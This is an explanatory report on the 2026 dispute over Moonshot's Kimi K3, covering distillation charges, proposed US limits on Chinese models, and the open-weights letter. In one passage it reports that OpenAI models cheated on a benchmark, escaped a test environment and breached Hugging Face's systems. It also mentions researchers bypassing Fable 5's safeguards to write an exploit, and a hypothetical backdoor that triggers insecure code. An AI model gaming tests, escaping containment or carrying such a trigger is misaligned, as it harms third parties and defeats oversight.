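On July 17, the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite reporting a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Chip stocks were already falling before K3 appeared, so its release explains only part of the decline. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, fell almost 30%, the largest drop Gordon reports. Investors seem to have worried about K3's competitors in both the US and China.

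The whole argument over K3 from July 16 to 24 took place before the model's weights were public. Moonshot's release page on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to July 27, when the weights were due. Until then, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's apps and API, as they would a closed model.

### The reported plan to bar Chinese models, July 19–20

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration from outside, wrote on Sunday, July 19, that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were reviving efforts to keep Chinese models out of the United States. According to its sources, the administration had considered four measures in 2025:

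- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exports need a license.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered an advisory that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
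- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation blocked all four. One of their allies, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left. Axios reported that "national security hawks" had become more vocal, but did not name any official who favoured a ban.

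One anonymous source close to the administration described the first three measures, and another described the draft rules. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Axios. The sources disagreed about what was happening in July. One described procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, while another described a campaign to publicize security weaknesses instead of a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* described the measures as a possible de facto ban, but no source told Axios that officials had decided on one.

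According to The Decoder's later summary of a *New York Times* account, five current or former officials and industry figures told the newspaper that the options had included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. This makes it likely that officials seriously discussed restrictions, but it does not confirm every measure Axios described.

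The sources in the Axios report talked about cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and the growing strength of Chinese models, but the report does not mention distillation. The same measures would have applied to a company that had collected all its own training data.

### Bessent and Kratsios, July 21–22

Bessent brought distillation into the argument on Tuesday, July 21. He told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", and that it could sanction foreign companies whose models were "stealing from our great companies" (HSToday, *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*). He added that the government was finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. He promised to look into this within "the coming days or week" (Reuters, in The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*).

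Bessent made the threat more specific in a post on X that week. He wrote that when covert, industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The condition implies that some distillation, perhaps even some covert distillation, would not count as theft. Bessent did not explain how the government would decide which distillation did.

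On Wednesday, July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Fable 5 to build K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged copying "a heist", and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also spoke of theft. But when OpenAI's Greg Brockman was asked the same day whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models, he said it was too early to tell.

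Kratsios separately alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. The United States bars sales of the GB300 to Chinese companies. Using chips in Thailand that someone else owns is less clearly illegal, because the rule on overseas data centres took effect only in November. If Kratsios is right about the purchase, the government could punish Moonshot under export law without proving distillation.

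A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered on X the next day. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian was not speaking for the company and did not deny that Moonshot had distilled other American models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

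China's Commerce Ministry issued a broader denial, rejecting the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and describes it as the government's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot. The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, which makes its denial less believable, as do Alibaba's own papers.

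### Whether Moonshot had time to distill Fable 5

Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and suspended it on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The general public could therefore use Fable 5 for about 18 of the 37 days between its first release and K3's on July 16.

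Eighteen days are enough to collect a useful amount of text. Anthropic later attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. Suppose Moonshot had sent Fable 5 that many requests and had kept the last week before the launch for filtering, training and tests:

11 days × 250,000 exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 5.5 billion tokens

That is more than the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's answers for fine-tuning late in training, so the joke about training a frontier model in fifteen days does not refute the accusation.

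But as Lambert argued, Fable 5 came out too late to shape much of K3. Two important parts of K3's design also come from research that Moonshot had published. In three of every four attention layers, Kimi Delta Attention uses a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Attention Residuals lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, a version of Attention Residuals matched a standard model while using 20% less training computation. Customers who query Fable 5 don't see its internal design, so its answers would have been little help in inventing either method.

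The dates make a limited contribution possible but do not show that it happened. Anthropic's September report, which focused on Opus-class models, gave the charge little support. Kratsios would have had a stronger case if he had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude in general, instead of naming the one model that the government had helped take offline for most of June.

### What a watermark could have shown

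When Bessent made his claim about watermarks, he did not name the American or Chinese models involved or describe a test that others could repeat. A deliberate watermark would be better evidence of copying than a resemblance to American models, which would prove little.

Such a watermark is a pattern in word choices that hardly matter to the reader. In the example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a model could complete "The weather today was cold and…" with either "overcast" or "grey". An ordinary model picks between them at random, while a watermarking model uses a secret key and the few preceding words to choose. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the choices across a long text follow it.

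*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student model can inherit a watermark from its teacher's text. In a simplified version of the method, a key divides the possible next words into two equal groups before each choice, and the teacher slightly favours one of them. A student trained on the teacher's text might then choose from the favoured group 51% of the time instead of 50%. In 1,000 words, that would mean 510 such choices where chance predicts 500, give or take 16, which is too small a difference to detect. In 100,000 words, it would mean 51,000 where chance predicts 50,000, give or take 158, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

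*TextSeal* (2026) describes a test of this kind for catching competitors. The researchers trained small student models on a teacher's reasoning traces, some watermarked and some not, and used the watermark key to score the students' predictions. The students learned mathematics about as well from watermarked traces as from ordinary ones, so a distiller would not notice the watermark from its model's results. In October, *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extended the idea to students that receive only scores for their own answers, not the teacher's text. That mark was still detectable after further training, although a deliberate attempt to remove it weakened it.

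These methods work only if the teacher's owner adds the mark before the copying starts. Anthropic announced on August 14 that "future" Claude models would carry a text watermark and that it was working to add one to older models, which implies that Claude's text did not carry it in July. Unless Anthropic had secretly marked some of its traffic, nobody could have found a true Claude watermark in K3. Bessent might have meant other companies' models. Google had already tested its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, on part of Gemini's traffic. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* found that, without a planted mark, the traces of copying were difficult to detect in the most realistic cases.

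Even a real Claude watermark would have been faint in code, which mattered most to the accusation because K3's most striking results were in coding. Code often has only one correct continuation, which leaves the watermark key few choices to influence. A positive test also could not show how Moonshot had obtained the text, because Claude's watermark does not identify customers and remains in marked answers collected from public web pages.

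The evidence made public in July for the watermark claim gives no reason to think that K3 in particular had copied an American model. The government could have made the claim persuasive by naming a Chinese model and the company whose watermark it carried, and by letting an independent examiner use the watermark key.

### From threats against companies to fears about open models

Bessent and Kratsios threatened companies that they believed had stolen from American ones. In the statements quoted above, neither man proposed to stop Americans from downloading open models or publishing their own, and Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Industry still feared, with some reason, limits on the models themselves.

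The Entity List connects the complaint about copying to limits on open models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered listing Chinese labs because of risks from their open models, and in July 2026, Bessent proposed listing them as a punishment for distillation. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the labs' technology without a license. An American business that used Kimi could therefore lose it whichever reason the government gave. Bessent said he supported open models, but that would do little for such a business if the makers of the best ones were listed.

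The government had also just shown that it could quickly interrupt access to a model. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related, less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had acted on a report describing how Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

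That order soon became part of the argument over distillation and open weights, though it concerned neither. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, criticizing the administration's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the order hurt the administration's own plan to export American AI. Z.ai used the order to advertise GLM-5.2, writing when it released the model a few days later that frontier intelligence should not "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

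Anthropic reported in its review of the incident that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit as Fable 5. If that ability justified restricting an American model with strong safeguards, officials could make the same case against Chinese models, a further worry for their users. Gordon wrote on the day of K3's release that the government could loosen its controls to keep American companies ahead, or that officials who wanted to hold China back could use K3 to demand more controls.

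On July 23, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The result made the security case against K3 itself look weaker and gave little support for treating the model as an emergency, though it did not rule out backdoors or future risks.

Many opponents of restrictions also suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of encouraging them. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks objected in June to limits on advanced American models. In July he accused the two companies of wanting open competitors gone. One of Axios' anonymous sources said that leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from a ban, which is a reason for suspicion, but there is little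 public evidence that they asked for one. Brockman told Axios that he personally had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, but Meta, which publishes open models, spent three times as much on lobbying.

The open letter appeared on July 24, four days after the report of a revived ban. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) links it to that report and to Bessent's interview. The signers opposed "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". That phrase covers both American and Chinese models and is much broader than what Bessent and Kratsios had threatened in public. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter mentioned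 neither China nor Moonshot.

Beijing, as well as Washington, might restrict the supply of Chinese models. President Xi Jinping promised on July 17 to encourage open source, but four days later Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from some Chinese companies.

The broader proposal lost support in Washington after the industry protested. According to the *New York Times* account, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's AI framework, which was built on voluntary cooperation with developers, left out open models. That decision did not withdraw Bessent's threat to sanction or list individual Chinese companies.

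## The open letter of July 24: what it says and who signed

The three-page open letter is mostly about open-weight models in general, with one paragraph on distillation near the end. In the text that Microsoft hosts, the signers compare today's choice about AI with the one the software industry faced in the 1980s, when open-source developers began publishing code that anyone could study and change. Such code now supports most of the internet, and the signers hope that American open-weight models will become as widely useful.

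### The case for open weights

The signers' first economic argument is that a start-up or university that can download an advanced model doesn't have to train one from scratch or pay a closed model's price for every task. They would keep the most powerful models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialized ones elsewhere. A hospital, for example, could sort referral letters with a small model on its own servers and pay for Claude only in difficult cases. The signers also argue that open weights increase competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers, as well as among the companies that train models.

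Open weights also give customers control. A company that builds its products on a closed model may find it hard to switch, and may lose some of what it has learned if it does. A company with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and decide where to run it.

The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But the signers do not conclude that governments should prohibit publication. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that an economy that relies on a few of them has "single points of failure".

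An incident that month illustrates both points. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, one of the first signers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused for security reasons, so it used open models it could run itself. Closed-model companies might have solved that problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, but Hugging Face did not have such access at the time.

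The comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because nobody can read billions of weights line by line as a programmer can read source code. Wang Zhiyuan's Huxiu commentary *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026) argues that the signers have quietly replaced "transparent, so safe" with "testable, so safe".

Testing a model's weights directly has advantages. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) explains that researchers who use an API see mainly the final answers and cannot easily separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the owner's instructions and filters. But even researchers with the weights may miss a problem that no test was designed to find.

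The signers ask policymakers to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also want the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Tom's Hardware quoted them as opposing "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", but that phrase does not appear in the letter. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. The signers give no explicit standard for when restrictions would be justified, but they prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

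### The paragraph on distillation

The signers warn policymakers not to "conflate" legitimate techniques such as distillation with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks rather than sweeping restrictions on techniques" that matter to innovation.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called the letter's support for distillation its only surprising part. Yet the main accusers had not proposed restricting ordinary distillation. Bessent's supporters could call his threat against particular companies a targeted legal measure, while his opponents could reply that listing Moonshot would also hurt American users of Kimi who had deceived nobody. The letter's paragraph on distillation does not settle this dispute.

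The letter also doesn't define "commercial frameworks". The term could mean licences that let developers pay to train on a closed model's outputs, or agreements between providers to share information about suspicious accounts. Neither would necessarily require a new law.

The signers also don't explain what should happen to a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Suppose a court found that Moonshot had used false accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Kimi K3. A fine would punish Moonshot but leave K3 in use, while a ban on K3 would affect every American company that had built a product on it. Companies that disagree about which remedy is right could still sign the letter.

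Wang objects that the signers treat fraudulent data collection as part of a broad tradition of improving on earlier technology. This objection is partly unfair, because the signers explicitly separate unlawful extraction from that tradition. But Wang is right that they offer no test for telling the two apart.

The letter takes no position on the accusation against Moonshot. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's business with corporate customers, rejected the accusation in an interview cited in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He attributed K3's improvement mainly to original architecture and denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. His account would not rule out some late fine-tuning on Claude's answers.

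### What the silence about China leaves open

The signers never mention China, Moonshot or any Chinese model, although K3's release prompted their campaign. They write about American leadership and an American "open ecosystem", but don't say whether American companies should be free to build that ecosystem on Chinese models.

The letter does not say whether Chinese models should remain available in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks they should, while another signer might prefer the government to exclude them and help American open models replace them. A ban on Kimi would restrict an open model and reduce the competition that the signers praise. But someone who considered Chinese models an immediate security threat could argue that such a ban was not premature. Leaving the question out made it easier for companies with different views of China to sign.

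Nearly 200 start-ups made a more explicit appeal through the new Little Tech Association, asking President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to adopt targeted safeguards instead of banning Chinese open models, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. The start-up investor Y Combinator joined that appeal and signed the open letter, which came out a day later.

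The letter did not mention China, so it also did not address the weakness of the American alternatives to Chinese models. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, had scored below Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. If the government banned Chinese models immediately, many American users of open models would have to accept a weaker one or pay for a closed one.

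Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, saw another difficulty: the American companies' case against restrictions resembled one that President Xi Jinping had made in Shanghai a week earlier. Xi had presented China as the champion of open AI and criticized "overstretching the national security concept". The resemblance was politically awkward, but Xi's support for open AI is not evidence against it.

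### Who organized the letter

Press accounts differ on which companies led the letter. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called it "Jensen Huang's letter", and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credited Huang with rallying the other companies. Shepard described a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, while Willison wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter.

Microsoft appears to have organized the letter. It hosts the text, managed the list of signers and provides the contact form for questions. Huang gave the letter much of its publicity with his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. But he introduced it there as "a letter Nvidia signed", according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

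No company has publicly claimed to have drafted the letter, but part of it resembles an argument that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made about a week earlier. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that customers of closed models were "paying twice", first in fees and then by handing over their know-how. The letter raises the same concern, that companies will "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build". Microsoft therefore probably wrote at least part of the letter, although other companies could have contributed the same idea.

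### From 25 signers to more than 270

The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The model developers among them, such as Meta and Mistral, had already published weights. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple were not among the first 25.

OpenAI signed within a day or two, when Google had not yet signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google had joined by the end of Sunday, July 26. The July and August versions make the same arguments in the same words, so Microsoft did not soften the text to win over the two companies.

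PPC Land counted 77 signers around July 27, and Willison counted 235 on August 2. A day later, Microsoft put the total at more than 270, and has since closed the list. The signers by then included Amazon, Intel, AMD and SpaceX, but not Anthropic or Apple.

The total exaggerates the number of independent signers. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub signed separately. As Wang pointed out, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz both signed, and so did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group they helped found in 2025. Several signers also supply evidence in this debate: Hugging Face, Mozilla, the testing site Arena and Interconnects AI, which publishes Lambert's articles on distillation.

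### What Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta stand to gain

Huang has been open about Nvidia's financial interest in open models. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told Axios on July 21 that excellent open models, including Chinese ones, "should be used", and that more use would "sell a lot more NVIDIA computers". Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, but most companies that run open models on their own servers have to buy chips from someone else. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, which could make users of open models its main customers.

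Nvidia also develops open models. According to 吕, it announced plans in March to spend $26 billion over five years on these models and the computing power, staff and developer community they need. Lambert reported that Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese ones, which gives it a direct interest in the letter's distillation paragraph too.

These interests are reasons to check Huang's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Huang called the fear of backdoors in Chinese models a "misconception", because customers can download the models and set their own safeguards. He is partly right, since a company that runs Kimi on its own isolated servers does not send its data to Moonshot. But a developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and moving the model to another server would not remove that behaviour.

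Microsoft earns money by renting out computing power through its Azure cloud. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that a wider choice of models gives customers more reason to stay on Azure, and that cheaper models improve the profit margins on Microsoft's own products. A more fragmented market would also keep any single AI developer from gaining too much power over Microsoft. Microsoft can benefit from closed models too, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

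The Decoder doubts that customers will share the savings from competition, which the letter says "drives down costs." Microsoft has replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in some Copilot products with its own MAI models, which are cheaper and, in The Decoder's view, weaker, but it has not cut the price. Competition may therefore lower what Microsoft pays for models without lowering what Copilot customers pay.

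Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, backed the letter, arguing that open source empowers people and prevents power from concentrating. On July 28, he extended the argument in an essay on giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence". 吕 argues that Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer free models, because they make it harder for competitors to charge high subscription prices.

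### Why OpenAI and Google could accuse and still sign

In February, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had disguised their access to its models. In July, it signed a letter defending both distillation and open weights. These positions are compatible because OpenAI objected to how DeepSeek's employees got its models' answers and what they used them for. It can want to stop that without wanting the government to restrict distillation in general or prevent companies from publishing weights.

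OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models but also publishes open ones. In August 2025 it released its first open model in several years (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). On the day the letter came out, before OpenAI signed, Sam Altman welcomed Huang's post and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI (杨, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters the previous day that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese ones.

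OpenAI has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions on Chinese models. Restrictions would weaken a group of cheaper competitors just as OpenAI prepares to go public. But Forlini suggests that the company may fear a government that decides which models it can offer. In June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, two weeks after the government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. If officials could keep Kimi off the market, they might find it easier to do the same to a future GPT model.

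Signing also required little of OpenAI, because the letter does not commit companies to publish their best models or let competitors train on their outputs.

Dean Ball, a member of OpenAI's policy staff, had publicly made nearly the opposite argument. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who had criticized the order against Fable 5, was joining the company to help shape its policy on advanced AI. A month later, cloudmagazin (2026) quoted him calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that if a free competitor quickly matches every leading model, investors have less reason to pay for the next one. Ball later clarified that he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI.

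The letter's signers expect competition to encourage innovation, while Ball expects it to remove the profits that pay for innovation. Both could be right, because cheap models may lead to more new applications while making it harder to finance the largest training projects.

Google's motives are less clear, because press accounts of its signing do not give the company's reasons. It can gain from both closed and open-weight models, since it sells access to its closed Gemini models, gives away its smaller Gemma models and rents out computing power on which customers can run other developers' models. Unlike OpenAI, it had not blamed a Chinese company for distillation in February. Its interest in enforcement grew later in the year, when Moonshot reportedly began distilling its models.

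Google also has reason to care about the word "premature". Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would test advanced models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding. Google can support such a system and still oppose restrictions that come before any testing.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

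Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on the company's website on July 27, after several days of pressure. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

Amodei argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. China could do that with a model it never published. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and a rule for legitimate American businesses would not stop them.

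He proposed tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. The chip controls would limit Nvidia's sales to China, so the two companies' interests conflict over chip sales as well as open weights.

Distillation did not keep Anthropic from signing. Amodei agreed with the letter that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with it. However, he described the distillation campaigns as "backed by an authoritarian state", which went further than the public evidence. Even the September advisory claimed only that the Chinese government was likely aware of them.

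Amodei's stated disagreement was about safety. The signers argued that broad access helps defenders and makes safeguards easier to develop, while he thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but producing and distributing a vaccine could take years even in a good case. A software company, by contrast, can often release a security fix within days.

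Amodei wanted developers to test for dangers before release, whereas the signers preferred protections tied to demonstrated harms. The difference matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw every copy if a serious danger appears only after publication. But a test based on predicted harm could block a model that would never have caused any.

Mandatory testing could stop some open releases, though it is not a ban. If a closed model failed a test, its developer might add a filter on its own servers and retake the test. Users of an open model could remove such a filter, so its developer would have to make the model itself safer. Amodei pointed to research on training methods that might help.

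Anthropic would benefit commercially if its rivals found it harder to release strong open models, and it too is preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic stokes fear of AI to win rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors. Amodei explicitly opposes a ban, which counts against the simplest version of that charge. He also wants to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Whether the rules would favour Anthropic depends on where regulators set the threshold and how much the tests cost.

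Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser questioned the signers' commitment to openness. He asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, and what Microsoft's support for openness meant for Windows and Office, 钟 reports. Developers replied with lists of projects that both companies had already opened. Schrittwieser's point about selective openness is fair, but it is not relevant to whether publishing model weights is dangerous.

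### Responses and rival proposals

Amanda Brock, who leads the British open-technology group OpenUK, praised the letter's "wise counsel" on security (Healey, 2026, *Tech leaders issue letter to train Uncle Sam*). Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* was neutral on open models. It doubted that they would remain sustainable but saw no reason to spend political effort on an immediate ban, because closed models were about six months ahead, which would give people time to prepare for dangers before open models caught up.

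On July 27, Nvidia followed the letter with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The next day, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

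The petition and the open letter do not directly contradict each other, and OpenAI was involved in both. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. But the two would be hard to reconcile if the government ordered a slowdown, because people who had already downloaded powerful models could keep improving them on their own machines.

The letter was one of several protests that preceded the administration's retreat from broad restrictions, so its own influence is hard to measure. Members of Congress also took up the subject in late July and early August, though not in direct response to the letter.

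Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on July 29 (Cotton, 2026). He supported the open letter's goal of more American open models and proposed building an American open ecosystem to compete with China's. But he also proposed barring government contractors from using Chinese models, which Huang would presumably oppose. He singled out Microsoft for considering using DeepSeek's technology in one of its Copilot products.

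Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, wrote to DoorDash on July 31 about its use of Chinese AI. By August 3, DoorDash was on Microsoft's list of the open letter's signers. The chairmen acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that businesses choose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility. They wanted to reduce reliance on these models by strengthening American open models, with tailored safeguards for sensitive uses.

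In a letter dated August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026), Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly argued that the administration's sudden, unexplained limits on American models encourage customers to adopt Chinese open models instead. They cited the order that took Fable 5 offline, after which the share price of a Chinese lab already on the Entity List roughly doubled. The senators gave six officials 30 days to explain what laws and standards they were using to restrict models.

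## What each proposed restriction would reach

By the summer of 2026, "restricting Chinese models" could mean putting their makers on a trade blacklist, freezing the makers' property, banning their technology from American systems or refusing to buy it with federal money. Industry also worried that the government might limit which weights American developers could publish. Most of these measures would still let a company run a Chinese model it had already downloaded.

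A hypothetical software company in Ohio downloaded Kimi K3 in August 2026, fine-tuned it on commercial contracts and began running the result on its own servers. It sells contract review to law firms and hopes to sell it to federal agencies. The company does not pay Moonshot or send it any data.

| Measure | Who must obey it | Could the Ohio company keep running its copy? | Position in early December 2026 |
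|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Anyone supplying Moonshot with American goods, software or technology | Yes | A threat since July; no reported listing |
| Blocking sanctions on Moonshot | All Americans and American companies | Unclear | A threat since July; no reported sanctions |
| Supply-chain ban on Chinese models | American sellers, hosts and possibly users | Not if the ban covered use | Drafts in 2025; no rule |
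| Export controls on American weights | American developers | Yes | No general rule |
| Model Theft Act | Federal agencies, and all Americans if sanctions follow | Yes, unless sanctions follow | Through a House committee; not law |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies | Yes, but it could not sell the service to them | A House bill since October 1 |
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | The Pentagon and its contractors | Yes, but probably not for defence work | In force |
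| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | The Pentagon | Yes, but it could not sell the service to the Pentagon | A proposal |
| November chip rule | Suppliers of advanced chips and the data centres that use them | Yes | In force since November 19 |

### The Entity List

Once the Commerce Department has put a foreign company on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology, and the department rarely grants one.

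Downloading a model transfers software from Moonshot rather than to it, so the Ohio company could keep running K3 after a listing and could download Moonshot's next model. It would need a licence to send Moonshot its own unpublished fine-tuned weights or private code. Paying Moonshot for technical support would not itself be an export, but describing an unpublished modification while asking for help might be.

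The Entity List does not require cutting off American access to a listed lab's technology. A listing might still have that effect in practice, and Axios reported in July that it would. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans could still download its GLM-5.2, the best open model before K3.

American cloud companies would face more risk. Just Security expects a listing to impose "meaningful screening and diligence burdens" on them and on services that pass queries to many models, if they do business with listed labs or their affiliates. A cautious cloud company might drop K3 to avoid the legal work. Its customers would then lose access to the model there, but the Ohio company would not be affected because it uses its own servers.

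In June, Reuters reported that an interagency committee had voted in 2025 to blacklist DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A listing normally follows soon after such a vote, but according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. This case against the company did not depend on distillation, so listing DeepSeek would not have shown that the government could prove copying.

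Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened Entity List designations in July, but Chinese labs had reason to doubt he would follow through. No listing over distillation had followed by mid-October, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A month later, Hansen was still urging the government to list the labs involved in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

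### Blocking sanctions and the exemption for information

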